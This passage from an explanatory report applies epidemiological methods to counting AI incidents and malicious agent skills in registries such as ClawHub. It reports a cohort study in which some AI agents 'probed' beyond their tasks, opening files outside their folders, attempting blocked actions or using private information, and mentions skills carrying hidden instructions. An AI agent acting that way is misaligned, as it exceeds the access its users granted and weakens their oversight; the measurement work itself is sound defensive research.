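The true failure rate in ordinary use was probably lower than in OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, but the researchers argue that this bias cancels out in a comparison of two periods if it is stable. If the true rate was a tenth of the test rate in both years, there would have been 240,000 and 400,000 harmful conversations, and the trend would be the same. However, the bias may not be stable, because OpenAI could have improved its model more on the kinds of conversation it tests than on others, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace.

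The case study therefore implies that, if OpenAI's test results reflect the trend across chatbots, harm per conversation fell. The framework produced no classification for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report their attempts.

### Estimating how many incidents no list recorded

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks.

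Suppose one database lists 300 AI incidents from a given year, another lists 200, and 40 appear in both. The first database found 40 of the second's 200 incidents, or 20%. If it found 20% of all incidents, its 300 entries imply a total of 1,500:

Total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both = (300 × 200) / 40 = 1,500

The two lists contain 460 different incidents, so about 1,040 are on neither. A version of the formula for small samples, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses, gives 1,475, with a 95% interval from about 1,105 to 1,845. That interval covers only chance variation. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions that the method also needs:

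- Appearing on one list doesn't change the chance of appearing on the other.
- Researchers can match entries about the same case correctly.
- Every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list.
- The population doesn't change between the two lists.

Two incident databases can meet the last condition if they cover the same dates and use the same definition. Matching incidents between them is harder because two reports may describe the same event differently. If researchers recognised only 30 of the 40 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 2,000.

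#### When famous incidents reach both lists

The first and third conditions are the least realistic. A front-page chatbot scandal will probably appear in every database, while a small company's lost files may not appear in any. Suppose the true total is 2,100 incidents, 100 of them famous.

| | Incidents | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Obscure | 2,000 | 250 | 160 | 20 |
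| All | 2,100 | 300 | 200 | 40 |

The formula still gives 1,500, which is 600 too low. Famous incidents inflate the overlap between the two lists and make both look more complete than they are. Applying the formula separately to famous and obscure incidents gives 100 and 2,000, which add up to the correct total of 2,100. This works only if researchers can measure fame and the lists are independent within each group.

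The estimate will be too high if one database covers mainly English-language news and the other mainly Chinese-language news, because they will share few incidents. It is more likely to be too low if the databases draw on the same media.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, show how to calculate a range instead of assuming independence. They describe the dependence with an odds ratio, which is 1 for independent lists and above 1 if incidents on one list are more likely to be on the other. For two lists:

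Incidents on neither list = odds ratio × (only on A × only on B) / on both

| Odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 520 | 980 |
| 1 | 1,040 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 2,080 | 2,540 |
| 3 | 3,120 | 3,580 |

Researchers can't tell from two lists alone which row is correct, so they have to justify a range using what they know about how the lists were compiled.

Dependence matters less when the lists overlap heavily. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, compared official death records for 2015 with a list *The Guardian* had compiled from news reports. They counted 487 deaths on both lists, 599 only on the newspaper's and 36 only in the official records. Assuming independence, they estimated that 44 deaths were on neither list, for a total of 1,166. When they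 assumed strong dependence, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 2.5, the total rose by 6%, to 1,233. The same odds ratio would roughly double the estimate of 1,500 AI incidents.

Public reports of attacks on health care are a closer comparison. Parada, Fast and colleagues (2023), in *Underestimating attacks*, matched two databases of attacks that took place in 2017. The databases held 165 and 122 events but shared only 33. They estimated a total of at least 637, while acknowledging that the data didn't meet the method's strict conditions. Their calculation subtracts one from the overlap, whereas the standard small-sample formula adds one and would give about 600. Well-known organisations were over-represented among the shared events, 27% of which affected Médecins Sans Frontières or the Red Cross, compared with 13% in the wider data. The true total was therefore probably higher than either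 estimate.

#### Databases that copy from each other

An incident can also appear on two lists because one database copied it from the other. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare this to setting aside some fish from the first catch and counting them again in the second. If list B had copied 20 of the 40 shared incidents from list A, only 180 of list B's entries and 20 of the matches would be independent finds. Excluding the copies would raise the estimate from 1,500 to 300 × 180 / 20 = 2,700. Comparing the Agent Incident Registry with the AI Incident Database would have this problem, because Kumar and colleagues searched existing incident databases for candidates.

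A third list lets researchers model some of the dependence between lists, but the estimate can then depend heavily on which model they choose. Jones and colleagues analysed three lists of people in England with drug problems, from treatment services, arrests and probation. The lists contained 192,551 people. Four models fitted the data perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000.

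There appears to be no published capture–recapture estimate of unreported AI incidents. The nearest application, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), estimates how many actions are missing from an agent's logs. Theodoro replayed agent sessions on a test system, interrupted its logging, and compared the estimates with the true count. When the estimate combined two activity logs with a separate record of the final results, its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing problems.) With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions out of more than 300. Both logs had lost records in the same interruptions, much as two news-based databases can both miss incidents that journalists don't cover.

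To calculate an incidence from even a perfect estimate of 1,500 incidents, researchers would need to know how much people used the AI systems involved.

### A cohort of 200 agents

Researchers can instead fix the denominator in advance by choosing a group and following every member, which epidemiologists call a cohort study. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) modelled its cohort study on the Nurses' Health Study, which has recorded American nurses' habits and illnesses since 1976. One analysis of its data on smoking and stroke covered 118,539 women and 908,447 person-years of follow-up.

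Jiang and Colditz set up 200 agents built on nine language models and gave each the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a simulated computer environment. Each agent kept a notebook from one task to the next. The researchers told the agents which files each task needed, but didn't tell them to open or avoid the others. All 200 agents finished, for a total of 3,600 tasks.

The main outcome was "probing", meaning going beyond the assignment. Examples include opening something outside the task folder, inspecting the machine's settings, attempting a blocked action or using private information found during the task. Agents probed in 641 tasks (18%), and 72 agents (36%) probed at least once.

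Both figures measure incidence, the first as the risk per task and the second as the risk per agent over 18 tasks. If every task had carried the same independent 18% risk, about 97% of the agents would have probed at least once. But probing was clustered, like the misaligned emails in the vending simulations. The 72 agents that probed did so in about nine of their 18 tasks on average, and the other 128 never did.

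Some of this clustering may come from the models, since agents built on the same model tend to behave alike. Treating the 200 agents as independent would give a 95% interval of about 29% to 43% for the share that probed. That interval is probably too narrow for conclusions about other models, because the cohort included only nine models. A different mix of the same models could also change the rate, although the researchers roughly matched the mix to developers' estimated shares of real use.

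#### How the researchers checked the scoring

The researchers used fixed rules, written before the study, to score every command in the agents' logs. A separate language model then assessed every task, and its judgements about probing matched the rule-based scores in 98.4% of tasks (Cohen's κ = 0.95). The researchers resolved the disagreements by hand. A human reviewer who could not see the scores checked 50 random tasks and reached the same result as the rules on all of them.

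The human check alone provides only limited evidence of the rules' accuracy. The reviewer found no errors in 50 tasks, which by the rule of three is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. If 18% of tasks involved probing, only about nine of the 50 would have, so the rules could have missed more than a quarter of probing tasks without the reviewer finding any misses.

The comparison with the language model is more informative because it covers all 3,600 tasks. The language model disagreed with the rules on about 58 of them. If the rules had wrongly flagged all of these, the true rate would be 16%, and if they had wrongly passed them all, it would be 19%. Detector error therefore matters little here, unless the rules and the language model made the same mistakes.

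Because the scoring was accurate, the 18% is a reliable estimate of how often these agents crossed a boundary that the study had defined. It is not a reliable estimate of how often they misbehaved or did something harmful, because the definition of probing covers anything from listing the contents of a neighbouring folder to using private information, and the researchers inferred nothing about intent.

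### Known denominators and real events

Jiang and Colditz say that their results don't show how deployed agents behave. Their agents all did one kind of work, in an environment with extra files they could explore. Agents that book travel or answer customers face different temptations and restrictions. Multiplying the 18% by the number of tasks that agents perform worldwide would therefore be unjustified, as would dividing the registry's 487 records by that number.

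Researchers can still use the cohort to answer questions that they couldn't answer with a database. All the agents had the same tasks, so the researchers could compare those that explored with those that didn't. After adjusting for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, they found that the odds of probing were about twice as high once an agent had opened an unnecessary file inside its folder. The 95% interval is wide (1.08 to 3.55), and the association may not be causal. An incident database doesn't allow even this comparison, because it has no records of agents that explored without causing an incident.

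Incident databases are more useful for rare and serious harm. If a cohort of 3,600 independent tasks produced no deleted databases, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,200, and it could be higher if the tasks were clustered. A single well-documented report proves that such a deletion can happen in real use. The number of reports doesn't show how often deletions happen, and an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, particularly for harm that victims may not notice or attribute to AI.

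Researchers could choose outcomes from incident reports and then measure their incidence in a cohort. Jiang and Colditz suggest that the same cohort design could follow deployed agents, which would combine real work with a known denominator, as studies of real sessions already do. Scoring would be harder, however, because real users seldom specify exactly what an agent may open. In the simulated environment, researchers could use a fixed rule to check whether an agent had left its task folder.

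## Repeating the measurement as the population changes

Jiang and Colditz followed the same 200 agents throughout. A registry's contents, however, change constantly as authors add, update and withdraw skills and moderators remove some. The registry also changes its scanners. If a scanner flags 5% of skills in March and 8% in June, attackers may have uploaded more malicious skills, or moderators may have become slower to remove them. But the mix of skills may also have shifted towards kinds that the scanner tends to flag, or somebody may have changed the scanner or its threshold.

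With subscripts for the two dates, the formula for apparent prevalence becomes:

p₁ = (1 − Sp₁) + J₁ × π₁

p₂ = (1 − Sp₂) + J₂ × π₂

The change in the flagged share then splits into three parts:

p₂ − p₁ = J₁ × (π₂ − π₁) + π₂ × (Se₂ − Se₁) + (1 − π₂) × (Sp₁ − Sp₂)

Uploads and removals of malicious skills change π. A new scanner, a new threshold or a different mix of skills changes Se and Sp.

Suppose the malicious share of a registry halves between March and June while the scanner's specificity slips by two points.

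| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 2% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 93% |
| Malicious and flagged | 1.80% | 0.90% |
| Harmless but flagged | 4.90% | 6.93% |
| Flagged share | 6.70% | 7.83% |

The fall in prevalence lowers the flagged share by 0.85 points, but the extra false positives raise it by 1.98 points. If researchers corrected both flagged shares with the error rates from March, they would get prevalence estimates of 2.0% and 3.3% and report that malicious skills had become much more common.

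Specificity can fall this much even if the scanner doesn't change. In an earlier example, a scanner flagged 2% of ordinary harmless skills and 50% of legitimate security tools. If security tools grow from 10% to 15% of the harmless skills, the false positive rate rises from 6.8% to 9.2%.

Changing the scanner can have a far larger effect. According to OpenClaw's figures for ClawHub, switching from VirusTotal to SkillSpector would raise a registry's flagged share from 8% to 49%.

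### ClawHub from March to July 2026

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub at three dates. They reconstructed a figure of 33,399 listings for 20 March, then counted 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. The registry grew by 95% between the first two dates. Of the listings present in June, 63% had been created in March and April, and by May the number of new listings had fallen to a fraction of its March peak.

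Even the size of the registry is uncertain. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted 48,682 skills in March, using the registry's public copy on GitHub. From that starting point, growth by June was only 34%. The two teams may have collected their data on different days of a very busy month, or one count may include deleted skills. Koc and colleagues counted 67,478 skills on 31 May, and combining their figure with Xiong and Zhang's would suggest that ClawHub shrank in June.

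Of the listings that Xiong and Zhang saw in June, 97.5% were still visible 22 days later. About 1,600 had disappeared, and about 4,500 others had appeared. Listings created after 20 March were more than twice as likely to disappear as older ones (3.3% against 1.5%). Malicious skills could still be disappearing quickly despite the low overall turnover. If 1% of June's listings were malicious, all of those roughly 650 skills could have been among the 1,600 that disappeared.

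Xiong and Zhang also tested whether a listing's features predict that it will stay visible. Their measure runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the listings that stayed visible tended to score higher on a given feature.

| Feature | March | June, all listings | June, only listings created by 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | −0.19 | 0.20 | −0.35 |
| Stars | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.21 |
| Contains scripts | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
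| More than one version | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

In the full June data, listings with more downloads seemed less likely to disappear, the reverse of the March pattern. But when the researchers looked only at older listings, those with more downloads were more likely to disappear. Age partly explains the difference, because older listings had had more time to collect downloads and were also less likely to disappear. Using the March pattern to adjust June's data for missing listings could therefore make the estimate worse.

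During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public GitHub copy of ClawHub's skill files went offline, and the registry stopped providing the text of users' comments. Their June crawl also overwrote most of the records from their March crawl because it reused the same storage.

These losses make it harder to explain why VirusTotal's flagged share on ClawHub fell from 36.20% around March to 7.8% in June. The addition of new, mostly harmless skills can't fully explain the drop. In June, 31,031 listings were from before the March cut-off. If 36.20% of those had still been flagged, that would have been about 11,200 skills, but VirusTotal flagged only 4,853 in total. Removals don't seem to be enough either, because by Xiong and Zhang's reconstruction only about 2,400 of March's listings had gone. Most likely, VirusTotal's verdicts or ClawHub's use of them changed, or the skills that had a VirusTotal result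 in March were not typical. Running the June version on the March files could help settle the question.

### How arrivals and removals determine prevalence

Suppose attackers upload 100 malicious skills every week, and each stays listed for eight weeks. The malicious skills listed on any day are those that attackers uploaded in the previous eight weeks, or 800. If moderators start removing each skill after one week, only 100 are listed at a time. In general:

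Malicious skills listed ≈ malicious uploads per week × average weeks until removal

Prevalence is the number of malicious skills divided by the size of the registry. In a registry of 40,000 skills, it would fall from 2% to 0.25% even though attackers are as active as before, so the fall is not evidence that they have lost interest. Users are still safer, because each malicious skill has less time to attract downloads.

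Epidemiologists use the same relation, which the public health teaching site HealthKnowledge gives as prevalence = incidence × average duration. According to the site, a treatment that prevents death without curing the disease raises prevalence.

The relation holds in a steady state, when arrivals, removals and the size of the population are roughly constant. Registries seldom meet this condition. If ClawHub had listed a constant 800 malicious skills throughout the spring of 2026, the malicious share would have halved from 2.4% to 1.2% only because the registry grew. Skills.sh grew even faster, from 2,179 skills to 40,285 in 20 days, and *Agent Skills* documents that most of the skills arrived in short spikes. Malicious uploads come in bursts too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February 2026 analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills to twelve accounts,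 one of which had published 677.

In *Incidence rates in dynamic populations*, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2012) account for a growing or shrinking population by dividing new cases by the average population over the period. ClawHub averaged about 49,300 listings between March and June, so 1,300 malicious uploads in those 13 weeks would be roughly two per 1,000 listings per week. The method assumes fairly even growth, so shorter periods would be better for a registry that grows in spurts.

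Counting arrivals requires a record of every malicious skill researchers find, including those that moderators later remove. Koi's cumulative total includes removed skills, so it is useful for this purpose even though it is a poor measure of prevalence. It rose from 341 to 824 in about two weeks in February, which suggests roughly 225 malicious uploads a week. The rate would be lower if some of those skills were already there during Koi's first audit and Koi missed them.

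#### What a single snapshot misses

Scans that are far apart miss most short-lived skills. Suppose attackers upload 100 malicious skills a week, and each stays in the registry for one week. If researchers scan the registry 13 weeks apart, attackers upload 1,300 malicious skills between the scans, and the second scan can find only the latest 100.

Low prevalence can coexist with high incidence, as it does for infections in care homes. Vicentini, Ricchizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the prevalence to incidence conversion method for healthcare associated infections*, studied four homes in Italy, where a typical infection lasted only a week. On the day of the survey, 1.47% of residents had an infection, but 67.3% of those followed for a year had at least one.

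Vicentini and colleagues also tried to calculate the incidence from the survey alone, which requires knowing how long infections last. The infections in the survey had begun a median of nine days earlier. The standard method doubles this figure to estimate the full duration, because a survey catches infections partway through. This gave 0.86 infections per 1,000 resident-days, while the follow-up study found 3.53. Using the seven-day duration from the follow-up raised the estimate to 2.22. The survey found three infections, so few that chance could explain the remaining gap, and even the original gap. Researchers studying a registry would face the same difficulty, because a snapshot shows how long malicious skills have been listed but not how long they will stay.

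Snapshots also over-represent long-lasting cases. Suppose 90 of the 100 weekly uploads are crude attacks that last one week, and ten are subtle ones that last twenty weeks. On any given day, 90 crude and 200 subtle skills are listed. The subtle attacks are 10% of uploads but 69% of the attacks a scan could find. *Incidence Proportion of Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Doerken, Zingg and colleagues, 2019) corrected for this bias in a survey of 1,314 hospital patients in Geneva. Giving less weight to patients with long stays cut the estimated share who acquired an infection from 17.0% to 6.1%.

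In older software registries, many malicious packages stayed available for a long time. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) reports that malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them, with a median of 67 days. The formula uses the average, so 100 malicious uploads a week would mean about 3,000 malicious packages available at once. Using the median instead would give fewer than 1,000. In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020), 20% of 339 newly discovered malicious packages had persisted for more than 400 days. The share among all malicious uploads was probably lower, because the researchers could discover only packages that nobody had removed yet.

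ClawHub shortened the time to removal, at least for known malware, when it adopted VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw's announcement, the registry blocks downloads of a skill as soon as VirusTotal labels it malicious, and rescans all active skills daily. Such a policy also affects later measurements, because if a registry delists everything one scanner recognises as malicious, the malicious skills that remain are the ones the scanner missed. The scanner's sensitivity on listed skills would then be close to zero, however well it performs on new uploads. Researchers would need another detector, or a record of all uploads, to estimate how many malicious skills there are.

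### A re-examination of Snyk's scan

Four months after Snyk's scan of February 2026, the author of flyingpenguin's *ToxicSkills Revisit* scanned a sample of 1,500 ClawHub skills.

The post doesn't explain how the author chose them. A set of text patterns modelled on Snyk's categories flagged 12.6% as critical, close to the 13.4% Snyk reported. That similarity alone doesn't show that the critical rate had hardly changed.

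The author declined to report a trend, because "the instrument, the definition, and the population all differ". Snyk used a detection engine with several models, while the new scan used text patterns followed by a language-model review. Snyk's critical category included hidden instructions written in ordinary prose, which the new method could not detect. The registry had also changed, and the eight skills and four authors that Snyk had named as still active were gone. Two more skills disappeared while the author was studying them.

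The language-model review upheld only 9 of the 188 critical flags. This suggests most of the 12.6% were false positives, but the author didn't measure how often the reviewing tool wrongly cleared a skill, only how often its findings were right (26 of 37). The true share of critical skills could therefore be higher than those nine imply.

The author did consider it fair to compare the size of the registry, and described 68,321 skills as a seventeenfold increase on the 3,984 that Snyk had scanned. But ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700 in the first half of February, so the increase to 68,321 was between sixfold and twenty-fourfold, depending on the starting date. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), had warned of such rapid change and said that its count of confirmed malicious skills would be out of date by publication.

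### When old error rates still apply

Researchers can reuse a scanner's sensitivity and specificity if the proportion of malicious skills has changed but the skills within each class, malicious and harmless, still resemble the earlier ones. Statisticians call this kind of change label shift or prior probability shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that corrections of the Rogan–Gladen type work well under label shift because the old error rates are still good estimates of the new ones.

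*Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) points out that most reports of this correction's performance come from controlled experiments with this kind of shift. Good results there therefore don't show that the correction will work on a registry, where the skills themselves change.

Attackers have a reason to change their methods once a scanner starts to catch them. By 16 February, about two weeks after its first report, Koi had identified around 25 new categories of malicious skill, including fake security scanners. Removing one campaign can also change a scanner's sensitivity. Suppose a scanner catches 99% of one large campaign's skills and 40% of other malicious skills. If the campaign accounts for 86% of all malicious skills, the scanner's sensitivity is about 91%. Once moderators remove the campaign, the sensitivity falls to 40%. If 1% of the remaining skills are malicious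 and the specificity is still 95%, correcting with the old sensitivity gives an estimated prevalence of only 0.4%.

New kinds of harmless skill affect specificity in the same way. Error rates can also change with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease that people have when a continuous quantity, such as blood sugar, exceeds a threshold. When the whole population becomes healthier, fewer people are ill, but those who are ill tend to be closer to the threshold and harder to detect, so sensitivity falls while specificity rises.

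Researchers can partly test for label shift without new labels if the scanner gives more than a yes-or-no answer. Suppose that in March it rated skills as follows:

| Risk rating | Malicious skills, March | Harmless skills, March | All skills, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| Medium | 30% | 8% | 17% |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 80% |

Under label shift, the June figures must be a weighted average of the two March columns. The high ratings imply that 1.7% of skills are malicious in June, but the medium ratings imply 41%. No single prevalence fits both, so something other than prevalence must have changed. Passing this test would not prove that the error rates are stable, because a new kind of harmless skill could receive the same mix of ratings as malicious ones.

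### A design for repeated measurement

To measure a trend, researchers need to save each skill's files, version and creation date along with the scanner's results, and store each snapshot separately so that a new crawl can't overwrite an old one. They need the files because a skill's content can change while its name stays the same. Li and colleagues found that 43% of ClawHub skills had a new version six months after their March snapshot. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) notes that earlier studies mainly treated skills as static.

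Snapshots also have to be frequent enough to catch malicious skills before they disappear. If such skills last a week, weekly scans would find nearly all of them and monthly scans about a quarter. Researchers could instead follow every skill uploaded in a given week until its removal, which would give them the arrival rate and the time to removal.

#### Keeping the detector constant

Scanning old and new skills with the same version of a detector keeps updates to the detector from affecting the comparison. Li and colleagues did this for skills that depend on outside software with known security flaws. Of 1,555 such skills in March, 1,279 were still listed six months later, and the researchers rescanned them with the same version of their tool. Among the flaws whose status they could determine, 88.7% were still present, and developers had fixed only 1.7%. Following the same skills measures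 precisely how often developers repair them, but it leaves out skills uploaded since March.

A frozen detector can become outdated as attackers adapt, so researchers will sometimes have to replace it. They should then run both versions on both sets of skills. For example:

| | March skills | June skills |
|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| New scanner | 8.5% | 9.0% |

Someone who saw only the old scanner's March result and the new scanner's June result would report a rise from 6.0% to 9.0%. With either scanner alone, the rise is at most half a point, so at least 2.5 points of the reported rise come from switching scanners.

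Health surveys face the same problem when laboratories change their methods. NHANES, a national health survey in the United States, switched to a new way of measuring vitamin D in 2007. *Association of Serum 25-Hydroxyvitamin D Concentration with Breast Cancer Risk* describes how the survey's statisticians used regression to make the old and new results comparable. A test can also drift without being replaced. *Vitamin D Status and the Risk of Anemia in Community-Dwelling Adults* reports that NHANES used measurements of quality-control samples to adjust its 2003 to 2006 results for drift in the test. An archived set of skills could serve as the quality-control samples for an LLM judge. If the share of these files that the judge flags differs between March and June by more than it usually varies between runs, the judge has changed.

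#### Checking new samples by hand

A detector's error rates can change even if its software stays the same, so researchers also need to label a new random sample of flagged and unflagged skills at each date. Xiong and Zhang similarly recommend rechecking calibration after large changes in a registry's composition, and reporting when the listings were created. Reviewers' standards can drift too, which researchers could check by mixing archived skills into each new sample without telling the reviewers which are which.

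The samples have to be fairly large. In the earlier example, reviewers checked 100 flagged and 200 unflagged skills. If they did this before and after the malicious share fell from 1% to 0.5%, their estimate of the change would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, so they could easily miss the fall. For an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need to check about 1,300 skills at each date with the same ratio of flagged to unflagged skills, or about 4,700 if they drew them at random from the whole registry. With a limited budget, two large samples a year would be more useful than a small one every month. Between samples, researchers could use the frozen scanner to look for sudden changes worth checking more closely.
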